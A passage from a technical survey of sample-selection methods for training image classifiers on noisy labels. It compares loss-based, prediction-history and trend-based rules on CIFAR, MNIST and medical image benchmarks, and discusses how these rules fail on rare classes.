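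They then subtract a bonus that is larger for examples the network has seldom selected. The full score is

adjusted mean − σ² × (t + σ² ln(2t)/t²) / (n − σ²),

where t is the number of recent losses, n is the number of times the network selected the example in that window, and σ² sets the size of the bonus. The method uses this score in place of the current loss in Co-teaching. The formula comes from the lower end of a confidence interval for the mean loss, so an uncertain example gets the benefit of the doubt.

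With t = 5 and σ² = 0.1, an example selected five times gets a bonus of 0.10, and one selected once gets 0.56. An image with an adjusted mean of 1.10 and one selection therefore scores 0.54. This ranks it ahead of the first image above, which scores 0.68 if the network selected it every time. But when n = 0, the denominator is negative and the bonus becomes a penalty of about 5. Anyone who implements the printed formula needs a separate rule for examples with no selections in the window, which most need another chance to be selected.

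A second version removes outlying losses before averaging and uses a bonus proportional to 1/√n. Xia and colleagues tested windows of 3 to 8 losses for the first version and 10 to 15 for the second, because enough losses must remain after the outliers are removed. Accuracy changed little within these ranges. They tuned the size of the bonus by trying σ² values of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 on noisy held-out data.

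The next table separates the parts of the first version, all tested inside Co-teaching at 40% noise. The figures are test accuracies.

| Score | MNIST, symmetric | MNIST, pairwise | Fashion-MNIST, asymmetric | Fashion-MNIST, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current loss | 95.62% | 94.16% | 68.07% | 86.91% |
| Plain average | 97.78% | 95.01% | 71.03% | 86.95% |
| Adjusted average | 96.83% | 96.08% | 72.93% | 87.31% |
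| Current loss with bonus | 97.12% | 96.12% | 80.99% | 87.31% |
| Adjusted average with bonus | 98.31% | 97.71% | 83.14% | 88.20% |

Under asymmetric noise on Fashion-MNIST, the bonus alone added 13 points. The plain average alone added 3, which is less than the standard deviation across repeated runs. So most of the benefit in that setting came from trying neglected examples rather than from averaging losses.

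The bonus should matter most when some classes are rare. Xia and colleagues kept only 1% of MNIST's training examples for the digits 0 to 4, so these digits made up about 1% of the reduced training set. At 10% asymmetric noise, they made up 0.09% of the examples Co-teaching selected and 0.60% of those the new method selected. The new method's test accuracy was almost 30 points higher than the competing methods'.

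### Rejecting labels that the network has dropped

The fluctuation rule uses no losses and has no noise rate to estimate. Wei and colleagues warm up for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 or 30 on CIFAR-100, then select examples afresh at every epoch from the predictions of the last T epochs. They set T = 3 throughout. (Their formula compares predictions from epoch t − T to epoch t, which makes four epochs, but the text describes a memory of three.)

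The rule is meant to keep clean examples near the boundary between two classes, which often have high losses. Wei and colleagues argue that as the network improves, it settles on the right label for these examples but keeps changing its predictions for mislabelled ones. D's record fits this argument. Small-loss selection might have dropped D at the start, but the fluctuation rule never drops it.

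They also compared the fluctuation rule with majority voting on CIFAR-10. With 40% pairwise noise, the selection's F-score was 0.963 for the fluctuation rule and 0.862 for voting, and test accuracy was 89.74% for the fluctuation rule and 85.11% for voting. With 40% instance-dependent noise, the F-scores were 0.969 for the fluctuation rule and 0.846 for voting. Keeping every example would give an F-score of 0.75 in both settings.

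This comparison leaves two doubts. The first is about voting, which Wei and colleagues describe only briefly, as picking examples whose predictions are consistent, "right or wrong". Read literally, that would keep B as well, and a vote that counted only agreements with the label might do much better. The second is about the fluctuation rule. At 40% noise, the rule can reach an F-score of 0.963 only if it keeps at most about 12% of the mislabelled examples. If the experiments used the rule as printed, nearly nine in ten mislabelled examples must have had a fluctuation event within the short window.

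Both versions in this comparison used extra loss terms that discourage overconfident predictions. Without those terms, the fluctuation rule's F-score under pairwise noise was still 0.940, but test accuracy fell to 86.05%. So most of the difference in F-score comes from the selection rule, while the extra terms account for much of the method's final accuracy.

Wei and colleagues also replaced the small-loss step in three existing methods with the fluctuation rule. On CIFAR-10 with 40% pairwise noise, test accuracy rose from 82.7% to 84.9% for Co-teaching, from 83.9% to 86.8% for JoCoR, and from 93.4% to 94.1% for DivideMix. With symmetric noise, DivideMix's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 0.1 to 0.2 points. A better selection rule seems to improve accuracy less when a method already makes good use of the rejected images.

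### Waiting for the network to learn a label

Yuan and colleagues define an example's learning time as the first epoch by which the network has predicted the given label for k epochs in a row, for a chosen number k. With k = 2, the learning time is 2 for A and E and 4 for D, while B and C have none yet. E ties with A because later disagreements with the label don't change the learning time.

The method built on this score trains for longer than usual and removes the slowest examples:

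1. Train a new network on the current training set, and mark each example as learned when it reaches k agreements in a row.
2. Stop when the learned examples exceed a share 1 − m of the current set.
3. Discard the examples that the network has not yet learned.
4. Start again with a new network and the smaller set, until the total share removed reaches the estimated noise rate.

With m = 5%, for instance, the first round would cut 45,000 examples to about 42,750. This method starts with all the examples and removes only those whose labels look worst, so that the model has time to learn hard examples with clean labels. Most selection methods instead start with a small clean set and enlarge it.

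Yuan and colleagues ranked 45,000 examples, 27,000 of them clean, by learning time and by loss. The table shows the share of clean labels among the first 25,000 examples in each ranking and the share of wrong labels among the last 5,000. Random rankings would give 60% and 40%.

| Data and noise (40%) | Clean in first 25,000, by loss | Clean in first 25,000, by learning time | Wrong in last 5,000, by loss | Wrong in last 5,000, by learning time |
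|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 82.89% | 93.56% | 91.54% | 99.94% |
| CIFAR-10, instance-dependent | 71.38% | 81.51% | 77.28% | 99.30% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 78.49% | 95.06% | 84.68% | 98.86% |
| CIFAR-100, instance-dependent | 65.29% | 84.40% | 42.56% | 91.76% |

The slow end of the ranking identifies wrong labels very reliably, which supports removing a few labels at a time. However, the comparison puts the loss at a disadvantage, because both scores come from long training in which the network memorises many wrong labels. A loss from an earlier epoch would probably do better.

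The number of clean examples lost depends on the noise. On CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, cutting the noise rate from 40% to 20% removed about 11,000 wrong labels and only 89 clean examples. On CIFAR-100 with instance-dependent noise, removing a similar number of wrong labels also removed about 2,170 clean examples. Some wrong labels survived every round. The average rank of these examples was 22,341 with their wrong labels and would have been 28,452 with the right ones, so the wrong labels were easier for the network to fit.

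The repeated training is slow. On CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, Yuan and colleagues report that it took 9.5 hours, compared with 3.3 hours for Co-teaching. Removing fewer examples per round improved accuracy but required more rounds.

### Counting disagreements

Zhang and colleagues count the epochs at which the network's prediction differs from the given label, and call each one a "wrong event". The counts are 0 for A, 5 for B, 3 for C, and 2 each for D and E. If the network learns a label and never drops it, the count equals the number of epochs before it learned the label, so counts and learning times rank such examples in the same order. The two scores differ on examples like E, whose label the network learns and later drops.

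The method doesn't need a fixed cutoff for the count. For each given label, it fits two beta distributions to the counts, one for clean and one for mislabelled examples. A beta distribution can rise towards either end of its range, which suits counts that pile up near the minimum and the maximum. As in DivideMix, the fit gives each example a probability of being clean. Here, the method uses that probability to set the weight of the example's given label in the loss. Examples with intermediate counts get extra training that pushes the predictions for two altered copies of the image closer together.

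One comparison with the loss used a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise. The paper doesn't state which class counts as positive, but it must be the mislabelled one, because one entry combines a precision of 0.43 with a recall of 0.99. If the positive class were the clean examples, which are 60% of the data, a recall of 0.99 would mean a precision of at least 0.59. The table shows how well each score finds wrong labels, as precision / recall / F-score.

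| Epoch | Loss, cutoff 0.5 | Disagreements, cutoff 0.5 | Disagreements, cutoff 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 / 0.23 / 0.34 | 0.46 / 0.99 / 0.63 | 0.63 / 0.77 / 0.70 |
| 30 | 0.79 / 0.18 / 0.29 | 0.54 / 0.99 / 0.70 | 0.88 / 0.71 / 0.79 |
| 60 | 0.75 / 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.56 / 0.99 / 0.72 | 0.93 / 0.65 / 0.76 |

The count has the higher F-score at each epoch, but flagging every label as wrong would score 0.57. At epoch 60 with a cutoff of 0.5, the count flags almost every wrong label and about half of the clean ones, so selecting the remaining examples gives a precision of about 99% and a recall of about 48%. With a cutoff of 0.8, the selection has a precision of about 81% and a recall of about 97%.

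Comparing the two scores at the same cutoff is also unfair, because their distributions differ. A cutoff of 0.8 on the loss identifies practically no wrong labels. A better measure is the AUC, the probability that a random mislabelled example has a higher score than a random clean one. In the same setting, the loss's AUC fell from 0.84 at epoch 20 to 0.59 at epoch 100, while the count's stayed between 0.94 and 0.95. With 60% symmetric noise, the loss's AUC was close to the count's at epoch 20 (0.95 against 0.96) but fell to 0.63 by epoch 100.

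Zhang and colleagues also compared several scores within their own method on CIFAR-100, starting from a pretrained network. They varied how many epochs of history the method collected before weighted training began. The table shows final test accuracy with 40% instance-dependent noise.

| Score | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current loss | 78.2% | 76.9% | 74.6% | 68.8% |
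| Learning time | – | 72.9% | 75.2% | 80.2% |
| Forgetting events | – | 67.0% | 73.2% | 81.7% |
| Disagreements | 82.7% | 83.6% | 82.6% | 81.5% |

Learning time and forgetting events need a longer history because they carry little information until the network begins to fit the wrong labels. After eight epochs, forgetting events did as well as the count. Under 60% symmetric noise, the current loss did about as well as the count after one epoch (80.2% for both) and after two (81.1% against 80.9%), so early selection does not always need a history.

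A further test compared the count with the sum of the losses, which ranks examples the same way as mean loss. Under 60% symmetric, 40% asymmetric and 40% instance-dependent noise, the count gave test accuracies of 81.2%, 78.3% and 83.4%, the sum with the same type of fitted curves gave 80.1%, 75.9% and 79.1%, and the current loss gave 77.1%, 71.9% and 72.6%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the count's advantage to outliers, since a single disagreement can add a very large loss to the sum but adds only one to the count. They report that the count works less well above 90% noise.

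### Following the trend

*ChronoSelect* keeps four averages of the predicted probabilities and checks how they change. After epoch t, the update is

- m₄ ← ((t − 3)/(t + 1)) × m₄ + (4/(t + 1)) × p
- m₃ ← ((t − 2)/(t + 1)) × m₃ + (3/(t + 1)) × m₄
- m₂ ← ((t − 1)/(t + 1)) × m₂ + (2/(t + 1)) × m₃
- m₁ ← (t/(t + 1)) × m₁ + (1/(t + 1)) × m₂

where p is the latest prediction and the averages on the right are those from the previous epoch. The paper calls m₄ the "immediate" memory, but its weights spread over more and more epochs as training continues. Working through the formulas, the epochs in the four averages have mean positions of about 20, 40, 60 and 80 at epoch 100. The method thus compares four broad stages of the run.

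The network makes predictions for a weakly and a strongly altered copy of each image, with four averages for each. The method then sorts the examples into three groups:

- An example is clean if the loss of its given label falls at every step from m₁ to m₄ for both copies, and the two copies have the same top prediction at all four stages.
- It is a boundary example if the losses fall but the top predictions differ at some stage.
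- It is noisy if the losses don't fall at every step.

Training uses the ordinary loss for the clean group. For the boundary group, it uses a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. For the noisy group, it ignores the labels and pushes two networks to make similar predictions on those images.

A falling loss does not reliably show that a label is correct. Suppose a cat is mislabelled "tiger", and the averaged probability of "tiger" rises from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 as the network memorises the label. The loss falls from 2.30 to 1.20, 0.51 and 0.11, so the label passes the test. An easy clean image fails if the probability of its label goes from 0.990 to 0.995 and back to 0.990, even though it never drops below 0.99. The rule therefore depends on starting selection before the network memorises wrong labels, and on averaging to smooth out small reversals.

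### Memory and settings

| Rule | Stored for each example | Main settings | When it selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | one running total | number of epochs, noise rates | once, after a full run |
| Confidence bounds | recent losses and selections, for two networks | window of 3–8 or 10–15, size of bonus, noise rate | every batch |
| No fluctuation event | last three predictions | window, warm-up | every epoch |
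| Learning time | current streak and a learned flag | k, share removed per round, noise rate | end of each round |
| Disagreements | one count | epochs before weighting starts (five by default) | new weights every epoch |
| Four averages | eight sets of class probabilities | weights of the loss terms | every epoch |

Memory is a concern only for the last rule. It stores eight sets of probabilities per image, far fewer than a full history, but the size of each set grows with the number of classes. At four bytes per number, they take up 160 megabytes for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-100 and about 41 gigabytes for ImageNet. A count of disagreements needs one small integer per image, whatever the number of classes.

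### How long a history to use

Under the fluctuation rule, a longer window gives a clean example more chances to fail. Wei and colleagues found that small windows gave the best F-scores and accuracy. The earlier case of 6,000 clean and 4,000 mislabelled examples shows why, since at each epoch the network agrees with 90% of the clean labels and 30% of the wrong ones, independently of the other epochs.

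| Window | Precision, rule as printed | Precision, if the latest epoch must also agree | Recall, either version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 epochs | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 5 epochs | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| 10 epochs | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.39 |

With three epochs, the extra condition raises precision by 16 points with almost no loss of recall, because it removes examples like B. With ten, the rule discards most of the clean examples, because it rejects any example that fails in even one epoch. In practice, predictions depend on each other from epoch to epoch, so the loss of recall would be smaller.

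Votes and averages tolerate isolated lapses, but they react slowly when the record is long. If a network learns the label of a clean hard image at epoch 30, memorises the wrong label of another image at epoch 60, and never forgets either, a majority vote over the last five epochs accepts the clean image at epoch 32 and the mislabelled one at epoch 62. A majority vote over the whole record accepts them at epochs 59 and 119. At epoch 40, only the five-epoch vote classifies both images correctly, but by epoch 100 it has accepted the mislabelled image and only the whole-record vote is correct.

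The best window therefore depends on when the method selects examples. A method that selects during training needs a short window to pick up clean examples soon after the network learns them. If the method instead trains on everything first and selects once, it should use the whole run, because by the last epochs the network's predictions match nearly every label.

Ranking examples by their total number of disagreements avoids the delay of the majority vote. From epoch 30, the clean image has fewer disagreements than the mislabelled one. The gap reaches 30 at epoch 59 and stays there, because memorised labels add no more disagreements. Ranking by mean loss works in much the same way, because memorised examples add almost nothing to their total loss. Both rankings still need a keep rate or a fitted curve to set the cutoff.

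## Errors that a longer history does not correct

A longer history corrects selection decisions that change from epoch to epoch, but it doesn't help with a wrong label that the network predicts almost every time. Suppose the network's top prediction for a mislabelled example matches the given label with probability 0.95 at each epoch, independently of the other epochs. The chance of at least three matches in five epochs is then 99.9%, so a majority vote almost always keeps the example. Even a rule that requires all five matches keeps it 77% of the time.

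An average agreement rate can hide such examples. In the earlier case of 6,000 clean and 4,000 mislabelled examples, every wrong label matched the model's prediction in 30% of epochs. The average is also 30% if 800 of the wrong labels match in 95% of epochs and the other 3,200 match in 13.75%. The table shows how many wrong labels each rule keeps.

| Rule | All 4,000 match 30% of the time | 800 match 95% of the time, 3,200 match 13.75% |
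|---|---|---|
| One epoch | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Majority of 5 epochs | 652 | 866 |
| Majority of 21 epochs | 106 | 800 |

When all the wrong labels are equally unstable, voting over more epochs keeps removing them. In the mixed case, the vote soon removes nearly all of the 3,200 unstable labels and then stops improving. The vote also rejects clean examples whose labels the network rarely predicts, and a longer history only makes their rejection more certain.

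### Wrong labels that the network learns early

The wrong labels that survive a long vote are mostly on mislabelled easy examples, which seem to do more damage than other errors. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise, which leaves 30,000 clean images and 20,000 mislabelled ones. They trained a network on all the images, then sorted the mislabelled ones into five groups of 4,000 by learning time, the point at which the network's prediction had matched the given label twice in a row. For each group, they trained a new network from scratch on the 30,000 clean images plus that group.

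Each set had 34,000 images, 11.8% of them mislabelled, but test accuracy was clearly lower with the earliest-learned group than with the later ones. The same happened on CIFAR-100. Two selections with equal precision can therefore produce networks with different test accuracy. Rules that favour early learning, such as ranking by learning time, select the most harmful group first.

The wrong labels in the earliest group are easy to learn even for a network that has seen only correct ones. Yuan and colleagues tested this by training a network on the 30,000 clean images alone before adding each group. This network also learned the earliest group fastest, so the first network's training on so many other wrong labels cannot be the only reason it found these labels easy.

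They also used influence functions to estimate the harm done by individual examples. These functions approximate, without retraining the network, how an example changes the loss on clean held-out data. A positive score means the example does harm.

| Examples | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| First 4,000 mislabelled examples learned | 4.96 | 4.48 |
| Last 4,000 mislabelled examples learned | 3.01 | 3.26 |
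| First 4,000 clean examples learned | −2.22 | −1.89 |

The mean harm from early-learned wrong labels is about 65% greater than from late-learned ones, and the median harm is about 37% greater. Influence functions are approximate for deep networks, so the retraining experiment is stronger evidence, but their results are consistent.

A wrong label can be easy to learn when the picture contains something that usually goes with the wrong class. One of the images shows an airplane against a large area of sea and is labelled "ship". Another has a mostly orange background and is labelled "orange". Training on correctly labelled ships therefore also helps the network learn the wrong label for the airplane.

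Yuan and colleagues measured this resemblance on CIFAR-10 with 20% instance-dependent noise, using the features in the network's last layer before the class scores. For each mislabelled image, they divided the distance to the centre of the class it was wrongly labelled as by the distance to the centre of its true class. A ratio below 1 means the image is nearer the wrong class. The ratio was below 1 for 53.8% of the mislabelled easy examples but only 5.4% of the other mislabelled images, and the median ratios were 0.83 and 3.92 respectively.

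The size of this gap follows partly from the definitions. The early network predicts the wrong label for the easy examples, and the distances are measured in an early network's features, so these images should lie near the wrong class. The comparison shows that their features resemble those of the wrong class, but it doesn't independently explain why the network learned them early.

### Rechecking early choices with a later network

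Early Cutting, the method Yuan and colleagues propose, uses a later version of the network to recheck the examples that it learned early. It builds on Late Stopping, the method from the previous section that repeatedly removes the slowest-learned examples. Each round works as follows:

1. Train a network and keep the examples with the shortest learning times.
2. Take the earliest-learned two-thirds of these as candidates for removal.
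3. Evaluate the candidates with the network from the epoch at which it begins to overfit.
4. Remove a candidate if its loss is in the top 10%, its highest class probability is in the top 20%, and its input gradient is in the bottom 20%.

The method runs three rounds and then trains a final network on what remains. At 40% noise, each round keeps about 84% of the examples, so that about 60% remain after the third (0.84³ ≈ 0.6).

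Suppose the later network gives the airplane over the sea a probability of 0.97 for "airplane" and 0.02 for "ship". The given label, "ship", then has a loss of 3.91, and the network confidently predicts a different class. The input gradient measures how much the loss would change if the pixels changed slightly. A small gradient suggests that the disagreement doesn't depend on a minor detail of the picture.

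Few examples meet all three conditions. If the conditions were independent, 0.4% of the candidates (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2) would meet them, or about 100 out of 25,000. The actual numbers were similar. The table compares selection by learning time with and without Early Cutting, on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise. The last two columns are calculated from the published totals and percentages.

| Noise | Test accuracy without | Test accuracy with | Mislabelled examples removed | Clean examples removed |
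|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 89.39% | 89.66% | 55 | 43 |
| Asymmetric | 84.28% | 84.85% | 182 | 9 |
| Pairwise | 84.71% | 85.88% | 74 | 87 |
| Instance-dependent | 83.12% | 84.31% | 274 | 26 |

Under pairwise noise, more than half of the removed examples were clean, yet accuracy rose by 1.2 points. Yuan and colleagues argue that early-learned clean examples are often redundant, so losing a few does little harm. It is still surprising that removing 161 images produced a gain that large. The comparison doesn't include the variation between repeated runs. In the paper's main results for CIFAR-10 at 40% noise, Late Stopping alone had standard deviations of 0.24 points under instance-dependent noise and 1.01 under symmetric noise, so the smaller gains in the table may be due to chance.

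Most wrong labels remain after Early Cutting. Under instance-dependent noise, the share of wrong labels in the selected set fell only from 12.52% to 12.06%, which leaves more than 3,000. One reason is that the loss condition catches a wrong label only if the network learned it and later stopped predicting it, as in record E (1 1 1 0 0) from the previous section. If the network keeps predicting the wrong label, the later loss is low and the example stays in the selected set.

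Yuan and colleagues also left out each of Early Cutting's three conditions in turn. Accuracy was 84.57% with the full method and 83.12% without Early Cutting. Leaving out only the loss condition reduced accuracy to 82.36%, lower than without Early Cutting. The other two conditions alone remove examples on which the network is confident and stable, and many of those are clean. Accuracy was 84.10% without the confidence condition and 84.07% without the gradient condition. These differences are small, and the full method scored only 84.31% in the earlier table, apparently with the same noise.

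The paper's headline results are much higher, at 90.78% on CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise, but they come from a system that also trains two networks on each other's predictions and averages weights over time. The gain of about one point in the direct comparison is therefore the better measure of what the removals contribute. The removal step adds less than 1% to the training time.

### Clean examples with high losses

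Small-loss selection rejects many clean hard examples because, early in training, their losses can be as high as those of mislabelled examples.

Even with pretrained features, loss may not cleanly separate correctly labelled examples from mislabelled ones. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) trained a small classifier on features from DINOv2, a large pretrained image network whose weights stayed fixed. The loss distributions of clean and mislabelled examples overlapped by 53% to 61%, depending on the noise. The overlap was greatest with 40% asymmetric noise, where labels moved between similar classes, such as from melanoma to an ordinary mole.

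An overlap of 61% in that setting means that any rule based on loss has an average error rate of at least 30.5% across the two groups. That is still poor, since guessing would give 50%, but the paper overstates the problem when it concludes that loss cannot separate 61% of the examples.

How a loss changes can be more informative than its level. *Beyond Loss Values* (2026) compared mislabelled examples with the clean examples that had the highest average losses. Both groups started with similar losses, but the clean examples' losses then fell steadily while the mislabelled examples' losses moved erratically. However, the loss on a mislabelled example also falls once the network memorises the wrong label.

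### Tracking the gap to the other classes

Confidence Tracking, the method in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, compares how fast the probability of the given label rises with how fast the probability of each other class rises. The idea came from the noisiest human-labelled version of CIFAR-10. Among dog images with high average losses over the first 30 epochs, the probability of "dog" rose faster than that of any other class. For cats mislabelled "dog", the probability of "cat" rose slightly faster.

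Suppose two photographs are both labeled "dog", but one shows a dog and the other a cat. The network gives both the same probability of "dog" at every epoch. The gap is the probability of "dog" minus the probability of "cat".

| Epoch | "Dog", both photographs | "Cat", dog photograph | Gap | "Cat", cat photograph | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.21 | −0.09 | 0.23 | −0.11 |
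| 3 | 0.15 | 0.23 | −0.08 | 0.27 | −0.12 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.24 | −0.07 | 0.30 | −0.13 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 | 0.34 | −0.14 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.28 | −0.04 | 0.39 | −0.15 |

The loss falls from 2.30 to 1.43 for both photographs, so neither the current loss nor the mean loss distinguishes them. The agreement criterion rejects both at every epoch because the model always ranks "cat" above "dog". The photographs differ only in whether the gap between "cat" and "dog" widens or narrows during training.

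To decide whether a gap is rising, the method uses the Mann–Kendall test, which compares every pair of epochs. Each pair adds 1 to a total S if the later gap is larger, subtracts 1 if it is smaller, and adds nothing if the two are equal. As *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* sets out, if n epochs came in random order, S would have a mean of zero and a variance of

Var(S) = n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/18.

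For a positive S, the test score is

Z = (S − 1)/√Var(S).

The method computes Z for the gap to each other class and keeps the example if the smallest Z exceeds a cutoff, which is 2.33 at the default significance level of 0.01.

For the dog photograph, the gap rises in all 15 pairs of epochs, so S = 15, the variance is 28.3 and Z = 2.63. The photograph passes if the gaps to the remaining classes also rise clearly. For the cat photograph, S = −15, so it fails. Five epochs would not be enough, since even a gap that rises every time would give Z = 2.20. After 30 epochs, the gap must rise in at least 284 of the 435 pairs.

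The test uses only the order of the gaps, so a rise of 0.001 counts as much as a rise of 0.1. It can therefore accept a hard example whose probability is still low, but it can also reject an easy clean example whose probability has levelled off near 1. For this reason, Confidence Tracking keeps any example that either the test or another selection rule accepts. The significance level isn't a true error rate, because the test assumes independent observations and successive epochs are not independent. Changing the level from 0.01 to 0.05 or 0.10 usually made little difference to accuracy.

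The next table shows the effect on CIFAR-100 of adding Confidence Tracking to the two-curve fit from DivideMix. The figure for the fit alone comes first.

| Noise | Precision | Recall | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 99.86% → 99.71% | 71.11% → 83.36% | 69.59% → 71.37% |
| Symmetric, 50% | 98.97% → 98.33% | 69.46% → 79.61% | 63.95% → 65.17% |
| Asymmetric, 40% | 98.64% → 96.46% | 63.84% → 82.12% | 65.29% → 68.84% |
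| Human errors, 40% | 89.52% → 87.04% | 72.82% → 84.61% | 60.22% → 62.73% |

Recall rose by 10 to 18 points, and precision fell by at most 2.5. With 45,000 training images, of which 60% are clean, the figures for asymmetric noise imply that about 4,900 more clean examples were selected, along with 580 more mislabelled ones. With human labelling errors, the selection gained about 3,200 clean examples and 1,100 mislabelled ones, so roughly a quarter of the additions were mislabelled. That is much better than choosing at random from the rejected examples, about two-thirds of which were mislabelled.

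The gain from Confidence Tracking depends on the rule it supplements. It was largest with the two-curve fit, which had the lowest recall. With a more recent rule that sets a separate threshold for each example, recall under asymmetric noise still rose from 73.88% to 87.55%, but test accuracy under symmetric noise hardly changed, and on CIFAR-10 it fell slightly.

### When the trend points to the wrong label

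Confidence Tracking assumes that, early in training, the probability of the true class rises faster than that of any other class. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* confirms that the method would select wrong labels once they dominate training. Wrong labels did dominate in a run without selection. When the method and the two-curve fit were used together to remove examples, wrong labels did not dominate for most of the run.

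The paper's main stated limitation is that a network may fit wrong labels within the first few epochs on some datasets. Predictions recorded once per epoch then come too late to show the true class rising. The paper proposes training on part of the data at a time and recording predictions for all examples after each part, which takes more computation.

The usual order, in which a network fits clean examples first, can reverse at the very start of training. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), a three-layer network trained on MNIST with 5% or 20% of the labels wrong fitted mislabelled examples better than clean ones after one epoch. The network used the whole dataset for each update, so one epoch was a single step. With small batches, the effect weakened or disappeared, because each batch contains different wrong labels, which push the network in different directions.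 The result therefore applies more to very large batches than to ordinary training.

A mislabelled easy example can be a problem even when the order is normal for the rest of the dataset. If the sea in the airplane photograph makes the model's confidence in "ship" rise fastest, the trend test accepts the wrong label. Confidence Tracking also can't remove the example if the other rule has already kept it, because it only adds examples.

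### Losing a whole class

Selection can reject every clean example of a rare class. Suppose one class has 70% of the labels and another has 1%, and the network has so far learned only how common each label is. It assigns every image probabilities of 0.7 for the common class and 0.01 for the rare one. The loss is then 0.36 for every image with the common label and 4.61 for every image with the rare label, whether or not the label is right. A rule that drops the 20% of examples with the highest losses removes the whole rare class. Error accumulation can then keep the class out of every later selection.

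*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tests Co-teaching on DermaMNIST, a set of skin images with seven classes of unequal size. With 20% instance-dependent noise, Co-teaching kept almost all the clean examples of the largest class, but early in training it discarded every clean example of two smaller classes, and its accuracy on both was zero. Most of the mislabelled examples in the dataset had lower losses than the clean examples of these two classes.

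Ma and colleagues also tested DISC, which uses a longer history. It sets each image's threshold by averaging the network's highest probability for that image over past epochs. DISC kept nearly all the clean examples of the largest class but discarded every clean example of one of the classes that Co-teaching lost. A separate threshold for each image doesn't help when the network is confident in the common class at every epoch.

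Overall accuracy can hide a model's failure to recognize a class. On DermaMNIST with 20% noise, Co-teaching averaged 73.08% accuracy over the last five epochs, against 79.97% for ordinary training. With 50% noise, Co-teaching was ahead, at 65.65% against 55.43%, but it still did worse than ordinary training on most classes. Its overall accuracy was higher because the largest class dominates the average.

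To isolate the effect of class size, Ma and colleagues took PathMNIST, a set of tissue images with nine classes of similar size, and reduced the classes until the largest was 100 times the size of the smallest. On the original set with 20% noise, both Co-teaching and DISC beat ordinary training in every class. On the reduced set, they still had higher overall accuracy than ordinary training but did worse on the small classes. Both sets use images from the same source, so the imbalance is the likely cause.

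The damage may be serious in medicine. Co-teaching failed completely on the last two classes of DRTiD, a set of eye images that community health workers labeled with five grades of diabetic eye disease. In Ma and colleagues' list of the grades, the last two are the most severe.

Rules that reject examples with unstable predictions carry a similar risk. *CARE* (2026) points out that predictions for rare classes often vary more and that methods can mistake this variation for label noise. A single threshold then rejects valid rare examples while keeping common-class examples whose wrong labels the model predicts confidently. A rule that rejects an example after one fluctuation event would probably have the same bias.

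The class quotas described earlier prevent a class from disappearing, but they don't ensure that the kept labels are right. Suppose a dataset has 4,700 images of a common class and 70 of a rare one. If annotators give the rare label to 1% of the common images and 80% of the rare ones, 47 of the 103 images with the rare label are wrong. A quota keeps some of the 103, but choosing the correctly labeled ones still depends on the loss.

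Ma and colleagues calculated a separate threshold for each class from the logarithm of the class's size. The printed formula gives the rarest class the threshold meant for common classes, and vice versa, so anyone who implements the rule should check its direction. This rule and two other changes raised DISC's accuracy on DRTiD from 45.22% to 57.18%, compared with 46.36% for ordinary training. The experiment made all three changes at once, so it doesn't show how much the thresholds contributed or whether the rare classes recovered.

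### When one test catches both kinds of example

A rule that removes confident contradictions can also remove rare clean examples. For example, if a correctly labelled image of a rare skin disease looks like a common one, the network might give the common disease a probability of 0.97 and the rare one 0.02. The loss and confidence would then be the same as for the airplane labelled "ship", and the input gradient can be small for both images. If it is, Early Cutting would have no basis for removing one and keeping the other.

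Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that severe noise or strong class imbalance could make mislabelled easy examples hard to tell from clean hard examples of rare classes, and that the method might then remove valuable minority examples. Their argument about redundancy doesn't apply to rare classes. Losing 87 clean images made little difference on CIFAR-10, which has thousands of images per class, but could eliminate a class that has only 80.

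Early Cutting rechecks only the examples that the network learned early, so it does not remove rare examples that the network never learned. But the preceding step has probably already rejected those, because it keeps only the examples with the shortest learning times.

Changing the weights of suspicious examples avoids removing them outright. Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *LiLAW*, multiply each example's loss by a weight that depends on the probability of the given label, s, and the highest probability, m:

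weight = σ(αs − m) + σ(m − βs) + exp(−(δs − m)²/2),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The method adjusts α, β and δ during training, using a batch of held-out data that may itself contain wrong labels.

When the network very confidently contradicts a label, s is near 0 and m is near 1. The three parameters then have almost no effect, and the weight is about 1.61. A label that the network confidently predicts gets a weight of at most 2.5, so the contradicted example always gets at least 64% as much. LiLAW therefore can't drop a rare class altogether, but it also continues to train on the airplane labelled "ship". The rare-class example and the mislabelled airplane get the same weight because they have the same s and m.

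When a longer training history does not separate clean examples from mislabeled ones, telling them apart takes evidence from outside the training run, such as a second opinion on the label. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* warns that selection may treat uncommon items as noise, and suggests checking the results against user feedback.

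## Checking whether the selection worked

On a real dataset the true labels are unknown, so nobody can compute selection precision and recall directly. A few hundred hand-checked labels are enough to estimate them, and some cheaper tests can show that something has gone wrong. A full audit has five steps:

1. Before training, change the labels of some randomly chosen examples and record which ones. Run the whole procedure and count how many of these planted errors it rejects.
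2. Relabel by hand a random sample of the kept examples and another of the rejected ones.
3. Compute the share of examples kept for each given label.
4. Compare the sets kept at different epochs and in runs with different random seeds.
5. Train one network on the kept examples, one on all the data, and one on the data after removing the same number of examples at random. Compare them on test examples with hand-checked labels.

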